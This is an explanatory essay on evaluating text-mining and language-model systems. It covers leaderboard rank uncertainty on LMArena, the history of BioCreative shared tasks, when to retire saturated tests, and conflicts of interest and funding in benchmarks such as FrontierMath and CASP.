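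The paper adds that models with separate intervals often fail the paired test. That should be nearly impossible if both calculations use the same 95% level, since the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors. The paired test may have been stricter, for example because it corrected for the number of comparisons. In general, separate intervals are good evidence that two models differ, but models with overlapping intervals may differ too.

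Rank ranges from redrawing are least reliable for close models. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated leaderboards with a known true order. Bootstrap intervals contained a model's true rank about 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. If two models are equally good, one will still score higher on the actual test by chance, and the redraws tend to favour the same model because they all come from that test.

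Their alternative starts with a paired test of every two models. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. They make each test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. In the simulations with ties, the interval between these two ranks contained the true rank about 98% of the time.

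Even a correct interval depends on what the operator counts as one observation. In a second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. Every model had its own rank when they counted each answer as a separate observation, but many models tied when they counted each subject as one observation, leaving three candidates for fourth place.

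The first analysis tests whether a model is better on these particular questions, and the second tests whether it would probably be better on a new subject. Most readers want to know the latter. Changing the wording of the prompt mattered much less than changing the subject. In virology, the models were almost indistinguishable, so that subject contributed little to the ranking.

A very large test can also make differences statistically significant even when they are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two points, and ranking one model above another only if the evidence shows a lead larger than that. Two models half a point apart would then be tied, and someone choosing between them could decide by price or speed.

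### Rank spreads on LMArena

In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) showed a tie for rank 1. The site, now called Arena, has since given every model its own rank and added a "rank spread", which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. According to Arena, the best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the given model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the lower end of that model's interval.

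A recent version of Arena's text table begins like this:

| Rank | Company | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The leader's true rating could be as low as 1516. The second and third models could be as high as 1527 and 1517, so the leader might be third. The leader also has the fewest votes of the four and the widest interval, as new models often do. A rating based on few votes is more likely to be too high or too low.

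Further down, the ranges of possible ranks are much wider. In Arena's version of the table without tied votes, the model in 41st place could be anywhere from 25th to 55th, and one in 31st place, with only 2,989 votes, could be anywhere from 13th to 59th.

According to Arena, two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is too generous because it can tie models whose score intervals don't overlap. The first and fourth models in the table both have 3 in their rank spreads, but the fourth's interval ends at 1513 and the first's begins at 1516. Readers should compare the intervals instead.

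The site's overview page shows less of this than the full table. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) named Gemini 4 Carbon the "frontier" model with a 7-point lead over the second, which by the site's formula means winning 51% of direct comparisons. It also named the same model in the category for software and IT questions, where a one-point lead means winning 50.1%. Such ties were easier to see when models could share first place.

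### What the vote intervals leave out

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined how few votes would have to be removed to change the top of a leaderboard. Because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated each vote's effect on the rating gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. On the site then called Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, changed the leader.

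Huang and colleagues' method searches for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, and chance would rarely remove those votes together. Two nearly tied models can swap places after any small change, so the result doesn't undermine a table that already shows them as tied. The method is more useful for checking leads that look secure, and it takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It can miss some fragile rankings, so passing the check doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

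They found that rankings based on MT-bench, which uses a smaller set of carefully written questions and expert judges, were notably more robust. Rankings based on human votes and those based on model judgments were about equally fragile overall.

The way ratings are calculated can matter too. Chatbot Arena once used Elo, the chess rating system. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) notes that Elo has a setting for how far a single win or loss moves a rating. LMArena has since published the program that calculates its current ratings, so outsiders can check how it uses the votes.

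A leaderboard's intervals can narrow because it has added votes on different kinds of requests. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. The extra votes narrow the intervals, but these chats contain longer and harder requests and more programming. The operators also found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. They corrected for both biases, but the ratings now cover a somewhat different mix of requests, and the intervals do not account for that change.

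A single ranking can also hide disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth. Every pair of models has the same head-to-head win rate in both populations, so the leaderboard ranking is also the same, with a first and f last.

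In the second population, anyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them, whereas in the first, 40% of users would be happiest with the model in last place. More votes would not reveal this difference, because the two populations produce the same totals. An operator could look for it by ranking models separately for different groups of users or kinds of request, or by comparing the votes that the same visitor casts on several pairs.

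## Reusing, comparing and retiring a test

BioCreative's best gene mention score rose between the first and second editions, but the second edition also had corrected answers and a larger training set, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better programs.

### Where the gene mention comparison starts

The organisers' two papers agree that the best F-measure in the second edition was 0.872, but they disagree about the best score in the first. Krallinger and colleagues report 0.822, while *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition* reports 0.836.

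The original results support neither figure as the best score. *BioCreAtIvE Task 1A* (Yeh, Morgan and colleagues, 2005) reports on 15 teams. The top team, from Edinburgh and Stanford, scored 0.822 with its closed run, which used no outside word lists, and 0.832 with its best open run. No run scored 0.836. The team also reports 83.2% in its own paper, *A System for Identifying Named Entities in Biomedical Text* (Dingare, Nissim and colleagues, 2005).

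Krallinger and colleagues evidently used the closed run. The 0.836 may be a misprint for 0.832. The organisers could also have rescored the old runs against corrected answers, but this is less likely because their figure for the second-best team, 0.826, matches the original list. Since the second edition let teams use any resources, 0.832 is the fairest starting point, and the gain is 0.040.

Chance differences between the test sentences are unlikely to explain a gain of that size. Both tests were random samples from the same collection, and the organisers estimated by bootstrap that a system's score on another such sample would differ by no more than about 0.0123. The gain is more than three times that margin, although the margin is only a rough guide here because the organisers took it from comparisons of systems on the same sentences.

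The methods had changed too. In the second edition, 11 of 19 teams used conditional random fields, which label the words of a sentence jointly, compared with one of 15 teams in the first. The three best teams in the second edition also processed each sentence in both directions and combined the results, which only the winner had done in the first.

Corrections to the data could still account for part of the gain. In *Exploring the boundaries*, Finkel, Dingare and colleagues (2005) found that some of the winning system's apparent mistakes in the first edition were errors in the answer key. For instance, the key had "nuclear factor" where the text said "nuclear factor Y", and it left out SGOT, a well-known enzyme. Fixing such errors raises a good system's score even if the system stays the same.

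The organisers acknowledged that they did not know how the old systems would have done on the corrected data. They could have found out part of the answer cheaply. The first edition's test sentences had become training data for the second, so corrected answers for them existed, and the organisers could have converted the old runs to the new format and rescored them. Measuring the effect of the extra training data would have required the old software as well. In this example, only the first and last scores are real:

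| System | Training data | Test | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition's best | Original, 10,000 sentences | First test, original answers | 0.832 |
| First edition's best | Original, 10,000 sentences | First test, corrected answers | 0.840 |
| First edition's best | Corrected, 15,000 sentences | Second test | 0.855 |
| Second edition's best | Corrected, 15,000 sentences | Second test | 0.872 |

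With these numbers, 0.008 of the gain would come from correcting the test answers, 0.015 from the new training data and test sentences, and 0.017 from better systems.

For this kind of comparison, BioASQ's organisers still run OAQA, an open-source program that led the rankings in earlier editions, as a baseline on part of each year's question-answering task (*Overview of BioASQ 2026*). If the questions are easier one year, OAQA's score should rise too. A leaderboard operator can do the same with an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and keep. A commercial model is less suitable because its maker may withdraw it.

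### A different species and a different key

For gene normalization, Krallinger and colleagues describe the second edition's best score of 0.81 as comparable to the first edition's scores for mouse and fly, which Hirschman and colleagues report as 0.79 and 0.82. But the second edition used human genes and provided 281 training abstracts annotated by experts, while the first provided 5,000 noisily annotated abstracts per organism. The scores suggest that human genes are about as hard to list as mouse or fly genes, as Krallinger and colleagues say, but they are weak evidence of whether systems improved or got worse.

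In the third edition, which used full papers and covered any species, the trend also depends on the answer key. *Soft tagging of overlapping high confidence gene mention variants* reports that, on the 50 papers that experts annotated, one team's run had an F-measure of 0.31 against the experts' answers and 0.56 against the silver standard.

### BioCreative's data after the workshops

Researchers kept using the data long after the workshops. In 2021, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft published BLURB, a suite of 13 datasets for comparing biomedical language models. It includes the 2006 gene mention data and the chemical and disease names from BioCreative's fifth edition. Their model, PubMedBERT, scored about 84.5% on the gene mention data. IBM's system had scored 87.2% in 2006, so the field seems to have gone backwards in 15 years.

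The difference probably comes from the scoring. BLURB uses a version of the data that keeps only the main annotation of each gene, whereas the 2006 scorer also accepted the listed alternatives. About 32% of the IBM system's correct answers matched an alternative. If the scorer had counted those as wrong, IBM's F-measure would have been 0.872 × 0.68 = 0.59. The runner-up relied on alternatives for only 14% of its correct answers and would have scored 0.75. Both teams built their systems for the 2006 rule and would have built them differently under the stricter one, so these figures do not show what they could have achieved, but they do show that 84.5% and 87.2% are not comparable.

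Programs trained on the data can also do much worse elsewhere. *A corpus of full-text journal articles is a robust evaluation tool* reports a test of BANNER, a gene-name program trained on the 2006 data, on CRAFT, a collection of full papers. The test used three ways of reconciling the two collections' definitions of a gene or protein. The best gave an F-measure of 0.41 with exact matching and 0.56 when an overlapping answer was enough, and the other two gave 0.21 and 0.28 with exact matching. Part of the drop therefore comes from the collections' disagreement about what to mark.

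### What the datasets contain

Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, examined nine datasets for finding biomedical names and linking them to database identifiers. They didn't run any systems on them. Instead, they wrote a program that calculates five kinds of statistics from the data:

- the number of annotations and how densely they occur
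- how many names each concept has, and how many concepts share a name
- the overlap between the training and test sets
- the years, journals and topics of the source papers
- the parts of a standard vocabulary that the annotations cover

Four of the nine datasets come from BioCreative tracks.

| Dataset (edition) | Texts | Annotations | Annotations per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEMDNER (IV) | 10,000 abstracts | 84,331 | 8.4 |
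| BC5CDR (V) | 1,500 abstracts | 29,271 | 19.5 |
| BioID (VI) | 13,697 figure captions | 102,742 | 7.5 |
| NLM-Chem (VII) | 150 full papers | 38,339 | 255.6 |

NLM-Chem has more annotations than BC5CDR but a tenth as many texts. A full paper repeats the same names many times, so its annotations provide less independent evidence than the same number spread over many abstracts.

The sources differ just as much. Almost all of CHEMDNER (97.7%) dates from 2013. BC5CDR covers 1968 to 2016 and 703 journals, while 83.2% of BioID comes from five journals. Datasets with the same label can also cover different subjects. Disorders caused by chemicals make up 5.8% of the disease annotations in BC5CDR, which the organisers built to study drug side effects, but only 0.05% in NCBI-Disease, a collection dominated by genetics papers. Leaman and colleagues reasonably conclude that a high score on one supports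 only limited claims about performance on the other, but they infer this from the datasets' contents and did not test it with a system.

Their overlap figures use the Jaccard index, the number of items found in both sets divided by the number found in either. For JNLPBA, a 2004 test of finding proteins, DNA, RNA and cells in abstracts, they report an overlap of 35.9% for words but only about 6.6% for exact names, and they suggest that the low overlap may partly explain why systems score low on it. But the index is always small when the training set is much larger than the test set. Suppose the training set has 10,000 different names and the test set has 1,500, of which 700 also occur in training. The index is 700/10,800, or 6.5%, although 47% of the test names occur in training. An organiser checking for leaks should calculate the share of test items that occur in the training data.

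Leaman and colleagues say that their statistics do not predict how systems will rank or whether a benchmark is saturated. Judging either requires the systems' answers.

### Recognising saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems can no longer raise their scores by getting better at the task. Organisers often look for saturation by checking whether scores are close to the level of agreement between experts. In 2006, experts agreed on about 90% of human genes. The best single system scored 0.81, so it had room to improve, but the best combination of all 20 systems reached 0.92.

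Agreement between experts is only a rough guide to when a test should be retired, because the test may still be useful after systems score above that figure. If two experts are each right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree on about 90% of the answers. A perfect system would score 95% against either expert's answers, and 100% if the experts had first corrected each other's mistakes. For gene mentions, Yeh and colleagues noted that nobody had formally measured agreement, so the organisers could not use this guide.

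Another sign is that the gaps between the best systems are smaller than the noise. In the first edition, the gaps between the top three gene mention teams were 0.6 and 0.2 points, and neither was statistically significant. A partial review of the test set had changed 0.4% of the answers, which is more than the smaller gap. But ties can also occur when a test is hard or small. The top two teams in the 2010 gene normalization task were statistically tied with scores of about 0.3, which left a lot of room for improvement.

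The best evidence of whether a test is saturated comes from checking the remaining errors. In 2006, all 19 teams missed the same 34 gene names. The organisers checked each one and found the answer key correct. Ten were common words used as names, such as "core", and four were single letters. The organisers also found that the key wrongly omitted two names that 17 teams had marked, but correcting such an error changes a typical score by only about 0.0001. The gene mention test was therefore not saturated at 0.872.

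JNLPBA may have been closer to its limit at a much lower score. The Edinburgh and Stanford team also entered that test and scored 70.1%. Two of its members independently reviewed 50 of the system's errors and attributed 34 or 35 to inconsistent annotation in the training or test data. In one case, the answer key left "lymphocytes" unmarked but marked it as a cell type two sentences later. The reviewers were not biologists, but they chose examples so similar that biology is unlikely to explain the difference in annotation. The number of categories does not seem to be the main reason for the low score. When Dingare and colleagues merged the protein, DNA and RNA categories and dropped the rest, the system still scored only 74.4%, compared with 83.2% on the similar BioCreative task.

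An organiser can do this check with a few days of expert time. Suppose the best system scores 93%, and experts find that 60 of 100 randomly chosen errors are mistakes in the answer key. The system's real error rate is then about 2.8% rather than the measured 7%, and a rival that scores 94% may match more of the faulty answers without being more accurate.

### Closing, extending or keeping a test

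BioASQ closed its oldest task in 2022, after ten years. Systems had to assign subject headings to new PubMed articles before curators at the US National Library of Medicine did, and the organisers scored them against the curators' headings. BioASQ's *Completed tasks* reports that methods improved by about 10% over the decade and that the task had fulfilled its goal, because the library had adopted fully automated indexing in mid-2022. Nentidis (2022) says in the slides *Overview of BioASQ task a* that the library's own indexing program had improved by almost 10%, largely by adopting ideas from BioASQ participants.

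The organisers have an interest in crediting their own task, but the library's decision to rely on software is stronger evidence of success than any score. The decision also meant that curators would no longer supply new answers. According to BioASQ's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the library began to automate part of the indexing in 2018 and announced in 2021 that it would extend this to all articles, so the organisers moved the last edition a few weeks earlier. Without curators, they would have had to pay experts to provide the headings, so the task could hardly have continued in its old form even if systems had still been improving.

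When a task is still useful, organisers can make it harder instead of retiring it. GutBrainIE, a BioASQ task on links between gut bacteria and brain disease, grew from about 1,500 annotated documents to more than 6,000 for its 2026 edition. The organisers kept two of the earlier subtasks, finding names and the relations between them, and added two in which systems must also link each name to an identifier in a standard vocabulary. The retained subtasks allow some comparison with the previous year, but higher scores on them could come from the extra training data.

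Organisers can also stop ranking systems on an old test but keep running it as a regression check, which software developers use to make sure a new version hasn't broken something that worked before. If a model's predecessors all scored about 95% and it scores 88%, its developers should look for a fault, perhaps in how it formats its answers. Contamination matters less here than in a ranking, because a fall in score is just as worrying even if contamination can make a rise meaningless.

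### Language-model benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Operators of language-model benchmarks have had to make these decisions much sooner than BioASQ did. In March 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, closed its Open LLM Leaderboard after about two years. Its maintainers said the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed and could encourage developers to pursue irrelevant gains.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it had helped clean up in 2024. It had audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and the best score at the time was about 81%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training.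 It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set, instead.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, replaced part of its test in early 2026. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds on nearly all of them, METR can't tell how much longer a task must be before the model fails half the time. The new version adds longer tasks and removes flawed ones, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

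Longer tasks also cost more to prepare, since a person needs three working days to complete a 24-hour task. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

### The case for a fixed old test

Replacing tests this often makes long-term trends harder to measure. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and notes that METR's estimated rate of progress rose greatly with the update. Someone who combined the old version's results for early models with the new version's results for later ones could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the models.

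A new test also has little history. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration on several measures and did not find one on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI noted that the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it had little statistical power to detect a change. An older test with five years of results would have had more, if its questions and scoring had stayed the same.

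This is a good reason to keep an old test running, but only while it can still distinguish between systems. If the best models have all reached 95% and most of the remaining errors are in the answer key, the chart will flatten however fast the models improve. Contamination can instead make newer models look better than they are.

An operator who replaces a test can keep the trend in scores usable by running the same systems on the old and new versions for a while, including some weak ones whose scores still differ on the old version. Each version needs its own version number, and a correction to the answers should count as a new version. If the operator has saved every system's answers, rescoring them against the corrected key takes almost no work. Had BioCreative done this, its readers would have had one starting figure for gene mentions instead of three.

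## Who runs, pays for and judges an evaluation

An evaluation needs someone to decide when to correct an answer key, retire a test or leave out a score, and someone to pay for the work. Chung-Chi Huang and Zhiyong Lu (2016), in *Community challenges in biomedical text mining over 10 years*, divide the people involved in a shared task into four groups: organisers, data producers, participants and end users. These groups have often overlapped in BioCreative, and Lu ran one of its tasks.

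### Who decided what in BioCreative

In the first BioCreative, MITRE ran the tasks on gene names and gene lists, and Valencia's group in Madrid ran the one on gene functions. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of the National Library of Medicine, supplied the sentences for the gene name task. The Madrid group left the judging of its task to curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute.

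The 2010 edition involved more bodies, which Arighi and colleagues list.

| Body | Work in 2010 | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI | Ran the gene normalization task | The score, and the inferred answers for papers that no expert read |
| Spanish National Cancer Research Centre | Ran the protein-interaction tasks | Which abstracts the experts classified, and the scores |
| MINT and BioGRID, two protein-interaction databases | Supplied expert answers | Which abstracts were relevant and which methods a paper used |
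| University of Delaware and MITRE | Ran the trial of interactive tools | How curators tested the tools |
| User Advisory Group | Annotated papers and tried the tools | Which genes in a paper counted as important |
| Participating teams | Submitted runs | Through their votes, which 50 papers the experts read and what the silver standard contained |

NCBI held the most roles. Its staff annotated papers alongside invited curators, adapted the algorithm that inferred the remaining answers, and calculated the scores. A team that disputed the answer for a gene would have had to complain to the people who had set and applied the rule. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by publishing the method and comparing its results with the experts' answers.

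The interaction databases had their own interest in a test that identified tools curators could use. Chatr-aryamontri and colleagues, who worked for MINT and BioGRID, explain that papers appear faster than all the interaction databases together can curate them, so the databases wanted better tools. MINT and IntAct, a database at the European Bioinformatics Institute, had also supplied answers for the 2006 interaction tasks.

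The way a supplier chooses papers can still affect the test. In 2010 BioGRID curated papers that the organisers had chosen, while MINT contributed papers from its routine work, including four that together reported almost 2,300 interactions. As a result, MINT's 66 papers contained 3,093 interactions and BioGRID's 157 papers only 954. The imbalance did little harm because the task scored the experimental methods in each paper. If it had pooled all the interactions, 76% of the answers would have come from MINT.

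### Organisers who also compete

An organiser who enters the contest may know the test data or the annotators' habits better than other teams do. Krallinger and Valencia seem to have been both organisers and entrants in the first BioCreative. They co-wrote the official evaluation of the gene-function task and a paper on a system for that task, both of which Hirschman and colleagues cite. Their advantage was probably limited, because the curators who prepared the answers worked for another institution.

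Founders also took on other roles. By 2005 Blaschke had moved to Bioalma, a Madrid company. *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition* lists him and a Bioalma colleague as authors, evidently because they were one of the competing teams. By 2008, according to *Text mining for biology*, Valencia was an executive editor of *Bioinformatics*, where participants might well submit papers.

Organisers can also write the answers themselves. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on rewriting medical abstracts for the public. For the 2023 test, three of the paper's authors each rewrote all 400 abstracts, and hired science writers supplied a fourth version of each. The main automatic score compared a system's text with these versions, so a system could gain points by writing like the organisers.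 Biomedical experts also judged the output, and the automatic scores generally did not match their judgments well. In 2024 the organisers wrote no reference versions for this task and relied on the experts.

In *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) listed such conflicts of interest among their concerns about shared tasks in language processing. They knew of no abuse and accepted that, when a task covers a rare language, its organisers might be among the few possible entrants. They asked organisers to state openly whether they or their annotators might take part.

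Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, replied with figures from about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016. They put each team's place on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last):

normalized rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

| Who entered | Entries | Average normalized rank | Submitted a system paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with no company members | 732 | 0.52 | 89.5% |
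| Teams with some company members | 85 | 0.22 | 95.3% |
| Company teams | 93 | 0.23 | 96.8% |
| Organisers | 56 | 0.08 | 98.2% |

Nissim and colleagues report that organisers took part in 5.8% of the tasks. That figure matches the organisers' share of entries in the table (56 of 966), so their share of tasks may have been different. Organisers mostly entered small tasks, with 3.5 teams on average, and Nissim and colleagues suggest that this may explain the organisers' good results.

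Small fields cannot fully explain the organisers' high placings. A team finishing in a random place would average 0.5 on this scale whether it had three rivals or 30, so an average of 0.08 means that organisers usually came first or close to it. They may have been the leading experts on a narrow subject, or their knowledge of the data may have helped them. The table cannot distinguish between these explanations.

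Researchers are divided on whether organisers should be allowed to enter their own tasks. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey in which 60% of 167 respondents leaned towards allowing it and 40% leaned against. Some supporters argued that a ban would discourage people from organising tasks. Some opponents suggested that organisers should provide a baseline and leave any other systems of their own unranked. That seems the best compromise, because readers still see the organisers' results and no participant is ranked below someone who has seen the answers.

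### Credit for every team

BioCreative has rewarded its participants mainly with publications. The 2006 gene mention overview, which summarises every team's system, has 34 authors, most of them members of competing teams. The 2010 gene normalization overview has 28 authors, only two of whom ran the task. The organisers said the competition was not a horse race, which is easier to believe when even the last-placed team gets a publication.

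In 2025, the ToxHabits organizers still used their *Publications* page to invite every team that submitted predictions to write a four-to-six-page system paper for the proceedings, subject to peer review.

Annotators can go uncredited. In the survey, respondents leaned towards naming a task's organisers as authors of its overview paper, and split about evenly on whether to add the lead annotators. One respondent had never received credit on such papers for annotation work. In 2010 the curators of MINT and BioGRID were authors of a separate paper on their part in the edition, which credited them and gave readers their own account of the answers they had made.

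Sharing authorship with the teams may also make it awkward for organisers to write that a team's method was unsound or its description too vague. An overview can avoid this if the organisers alone sign the analysis and each team signs the description of its own system.

### A withdrawn run that still counted

In 2010, 14 teams submitted 37 runs for gene normalization. One team submitted its only run late and withdrew it before the organisers returned any results. Lu and colleagues left the run's score out of the tables at the team's request, which is why Arighi and colleagues count 13 teams and 36 runs. Lu and colleagues still used the run to choose the 50 papers for expert annotation and to build the silver standard, because they thought more data would give better estimates.

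The withdrawn run had as much influence as any other team's runs on which papers the experts read. In the 100 random draws that decided this, the run included for a team with three runs varied from draw to draw, but the withdrawn run was included in all 100.

The withdrawn run could also have changed the inferred answers. Suppose that all 14 teams had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, and that 1% of the returned genes were right, as in the earlier example. If three of the 13 remaining teams returned a gene, its probability of being right would be 0.02 without the withdrawn run. If that run also contained the gene, the probability would rise to 0.61 and the gene would enter the silver standard. The three teams would gain credit, and the other ten would lose it, because of a team that was not in the table.

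Lu and colleagues' statistical argument was reasonable, since a late run is not necessarily a bad one, and they told readers what they had done. But a team may withdraw because it has found a fault in its software, and readers can't judge how reliable a run's votes are without its score. The organisers could have built the silver standard both with and without the run and reported whether any team's rank changed.

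Withdrawing after the results is a bigger problem than withdrawing before them, because the teams that leave will mostly be those that did badly. Parra Escartín and colleagues noted in 2017 that a team might fear losing funding if it came last, and a company might fear losing sales. They suggested reporting only the top half of the ranking, or removing the names from the bottom half.

These two remedies affect readers very differently. In the 2006 gene mention task, the median F-measure of the 19 teams was 0.810. If the bottom nine had been left out of the table, the median would have been 0.861, and a typical program would have looked five points better than it was. Removing the names but keeping the scores would have protected the teams without changing the median, and it would have kept the weaker runs available for combining systems.

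A leaderboard operator could apply the same distinction by letting a company remove its name but not its score.

### Where the money comes from

EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, sponsored the first BioCreative workshop. Curators contributed more by spending months judging the gene-function submissions. According to Hirschman and colleagues, the organisers could recruit them because the task was so relevant to their own work.

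After the workshop, the organisers were looking for money for a second edition. The gene mention task would be cheap to repeat because they had sentences in reserve, but the gene-function task would not, and they wanted to cut the time curators spent on judging. The US National Science Foundation and later the Department of Energy helped pay for subsequent editions, while NCBI's staff worked on them as government employees.

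Even a famous series can lose its funding. BioCreative was modeled on CASP, the protein-structure contest where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy in 2020. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported CASP with a grant that began in 2012. The grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. In August 2025 *Science* reported that the money was running out and that the contest might end.

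CASP survived: according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) page, teams submitted predictions until 11 September 2026, and the conference was due to start on 30 November. The center counts 186 participating groups and 25,945 submissions. Its website still names an NIH institute as sponsor, so CASP may have received a new grant. Organisers who depend on one grant should still plan for a gap in funding, for instance by arranging for another institution to hold the data and the scoring program.

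Companies can provide much more support than CASP's 2024 award did. On the page for its 2026 *Protein Design Competition*, the laboratory company Adaptyv offers to make and test more than 5,000 proteins designed by entrants in five challenges, each lasting about a week. Adaptyv and Anthropic are paying over $1 million for the tests, and Anthropic is adding over $1 million in credits for its Claude models. The total is more than three times CASP's award.

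The sponsor's influence on the results should be small, because a laboratory test shows whether a protein works regardless of which model helped to design it. But academic teams could receive up to $50,000 in credits that can only be spent on one company's models, so if most of the winners use Claude, this will be weak evidence that Claude is better for the job. The organisers could help readers by publishing how many entrants used each model and how many of those entrants succeeded.

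### Does competition distort the research?

Besides criticizing conflicts of interest and withdrawals, Parra Escartín and colleagues argued in 2017 that competition encourages teams to keep methods secret, leave out failures and tune their programs to the score. They also worried that well-funded teams would win because they had more computing power.

Their later survey suggests that many participants recognised these problems. About 70% of those who had taken part in a shared task tended to report positive results rather than negative ones. Two-thirds tended to tune their systems to the score rather than to a real application, and 40% said they always did. 81% thought that well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage. Some respondents also complained that organisers changed the measure or the annotations partway through a task, or did not answer questions.

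Anyone could answer the survey online, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Despite the complaints, 62% of respondents were broadly satisfied with how organisers ran shared tasks. Many praised the contact with other researchers and the chance to learn a new subject quickly.

Nissim and colleagues accept most of the problems but would put progress in the field ahead of fair competition. In one of their examples, a 2013 machine-translation team raised its score by about 0.8% by using a computer with a terabyte of memory, which its rivals probably lacked. Banning such machines would have made the contest fairer, but no one would have learned what the extra memory could do.

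One proposal for shared tasks is a main track in which teams may use any data or software if they release it afterwards, with a second track for teams that can't. The data and software behind one year's winning system would then be available to everyone the next year. The proposal also includes a form for teams to complete after the evaluation, with a separate section for what did not work. Shared tasks are a good place to report failures because a team can usually publish its paper whether or not it did well.

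The proposal for two tracks suits current systems less well than the form does. Many strong systems, including the runner-up in MedHopQA, now depend on commercial models that teams cannot release. A release rule would move these systems to the second track and leave the main one without some of the best results. Organisers can still require teams to publish everything they control, including prompts, search settings and exact model names.

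The evidence that competition makes teams secretive is also mixed. In the table above, companies submitted system papers more often than other teams did, but survey respondents complained that industry papers often lacked detail. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could rebuild the systems.

The tendency to tune to the score is the hardest to change. Several respondents said they took part to win, so asking them to care less about the score is unlikely to work. Tuning does less harm when the task is close to users' real work, and BioCreative's organisers tried to design their tasks that way.

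### Who owns a language-model leaderboard?

LMArena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it became a company, raised $100 million from investors and began to sell evaluation services to model developers, so its customers can include the companies it ranks. The operators have a strong reason to protect the site's reputation, because few developers would pay for ratings that nobody trusted. But they also have a reason to avoid offending large customers, and readers can't tell from the ratings which reason prevailed when the operators wrote a rule about private testing or sampling.

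A leaderboard's ownership can change after it has earned its reputation. Scale AI, a data company, runs leaderboards on private test questions. In June 2025, Meta, whose models compete on such leaderboards, bought 49% of Scale. An operator should disclose such a stake next to the ranking, because readers may not have seen it in the news.

The best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It conceded that it should have bargained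 harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's funding.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The model tested in December was a different version, probably with more computing time, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems since then, so the April result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

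MINT and BioGRID contributed paid staff time to BioCreative and knew the answers, but they did not compete. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics test, could see most of the answers and competed. Few organisations would pay mathematicians to write hundreds of research-level problems, so without OpenAI's money there might have been no test. But a funder doesn't need to see the solutions, and Epoch AI later planned to withhold them for a set of 50 problems.

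Leaderboards also need a way to handle complaints. Parra Escartín and colleagues write that a shared task usually ends with an adjudication phase, when participants raise problems and confirm their results before the ranking is final. A leaderboard that updates continuously has no natural point for such a phase. Its operator could instead mark each new score as provisional for two weeks, so that the developer has time to report a technical fault. The operator could also publish every complaint along with the decision on it.

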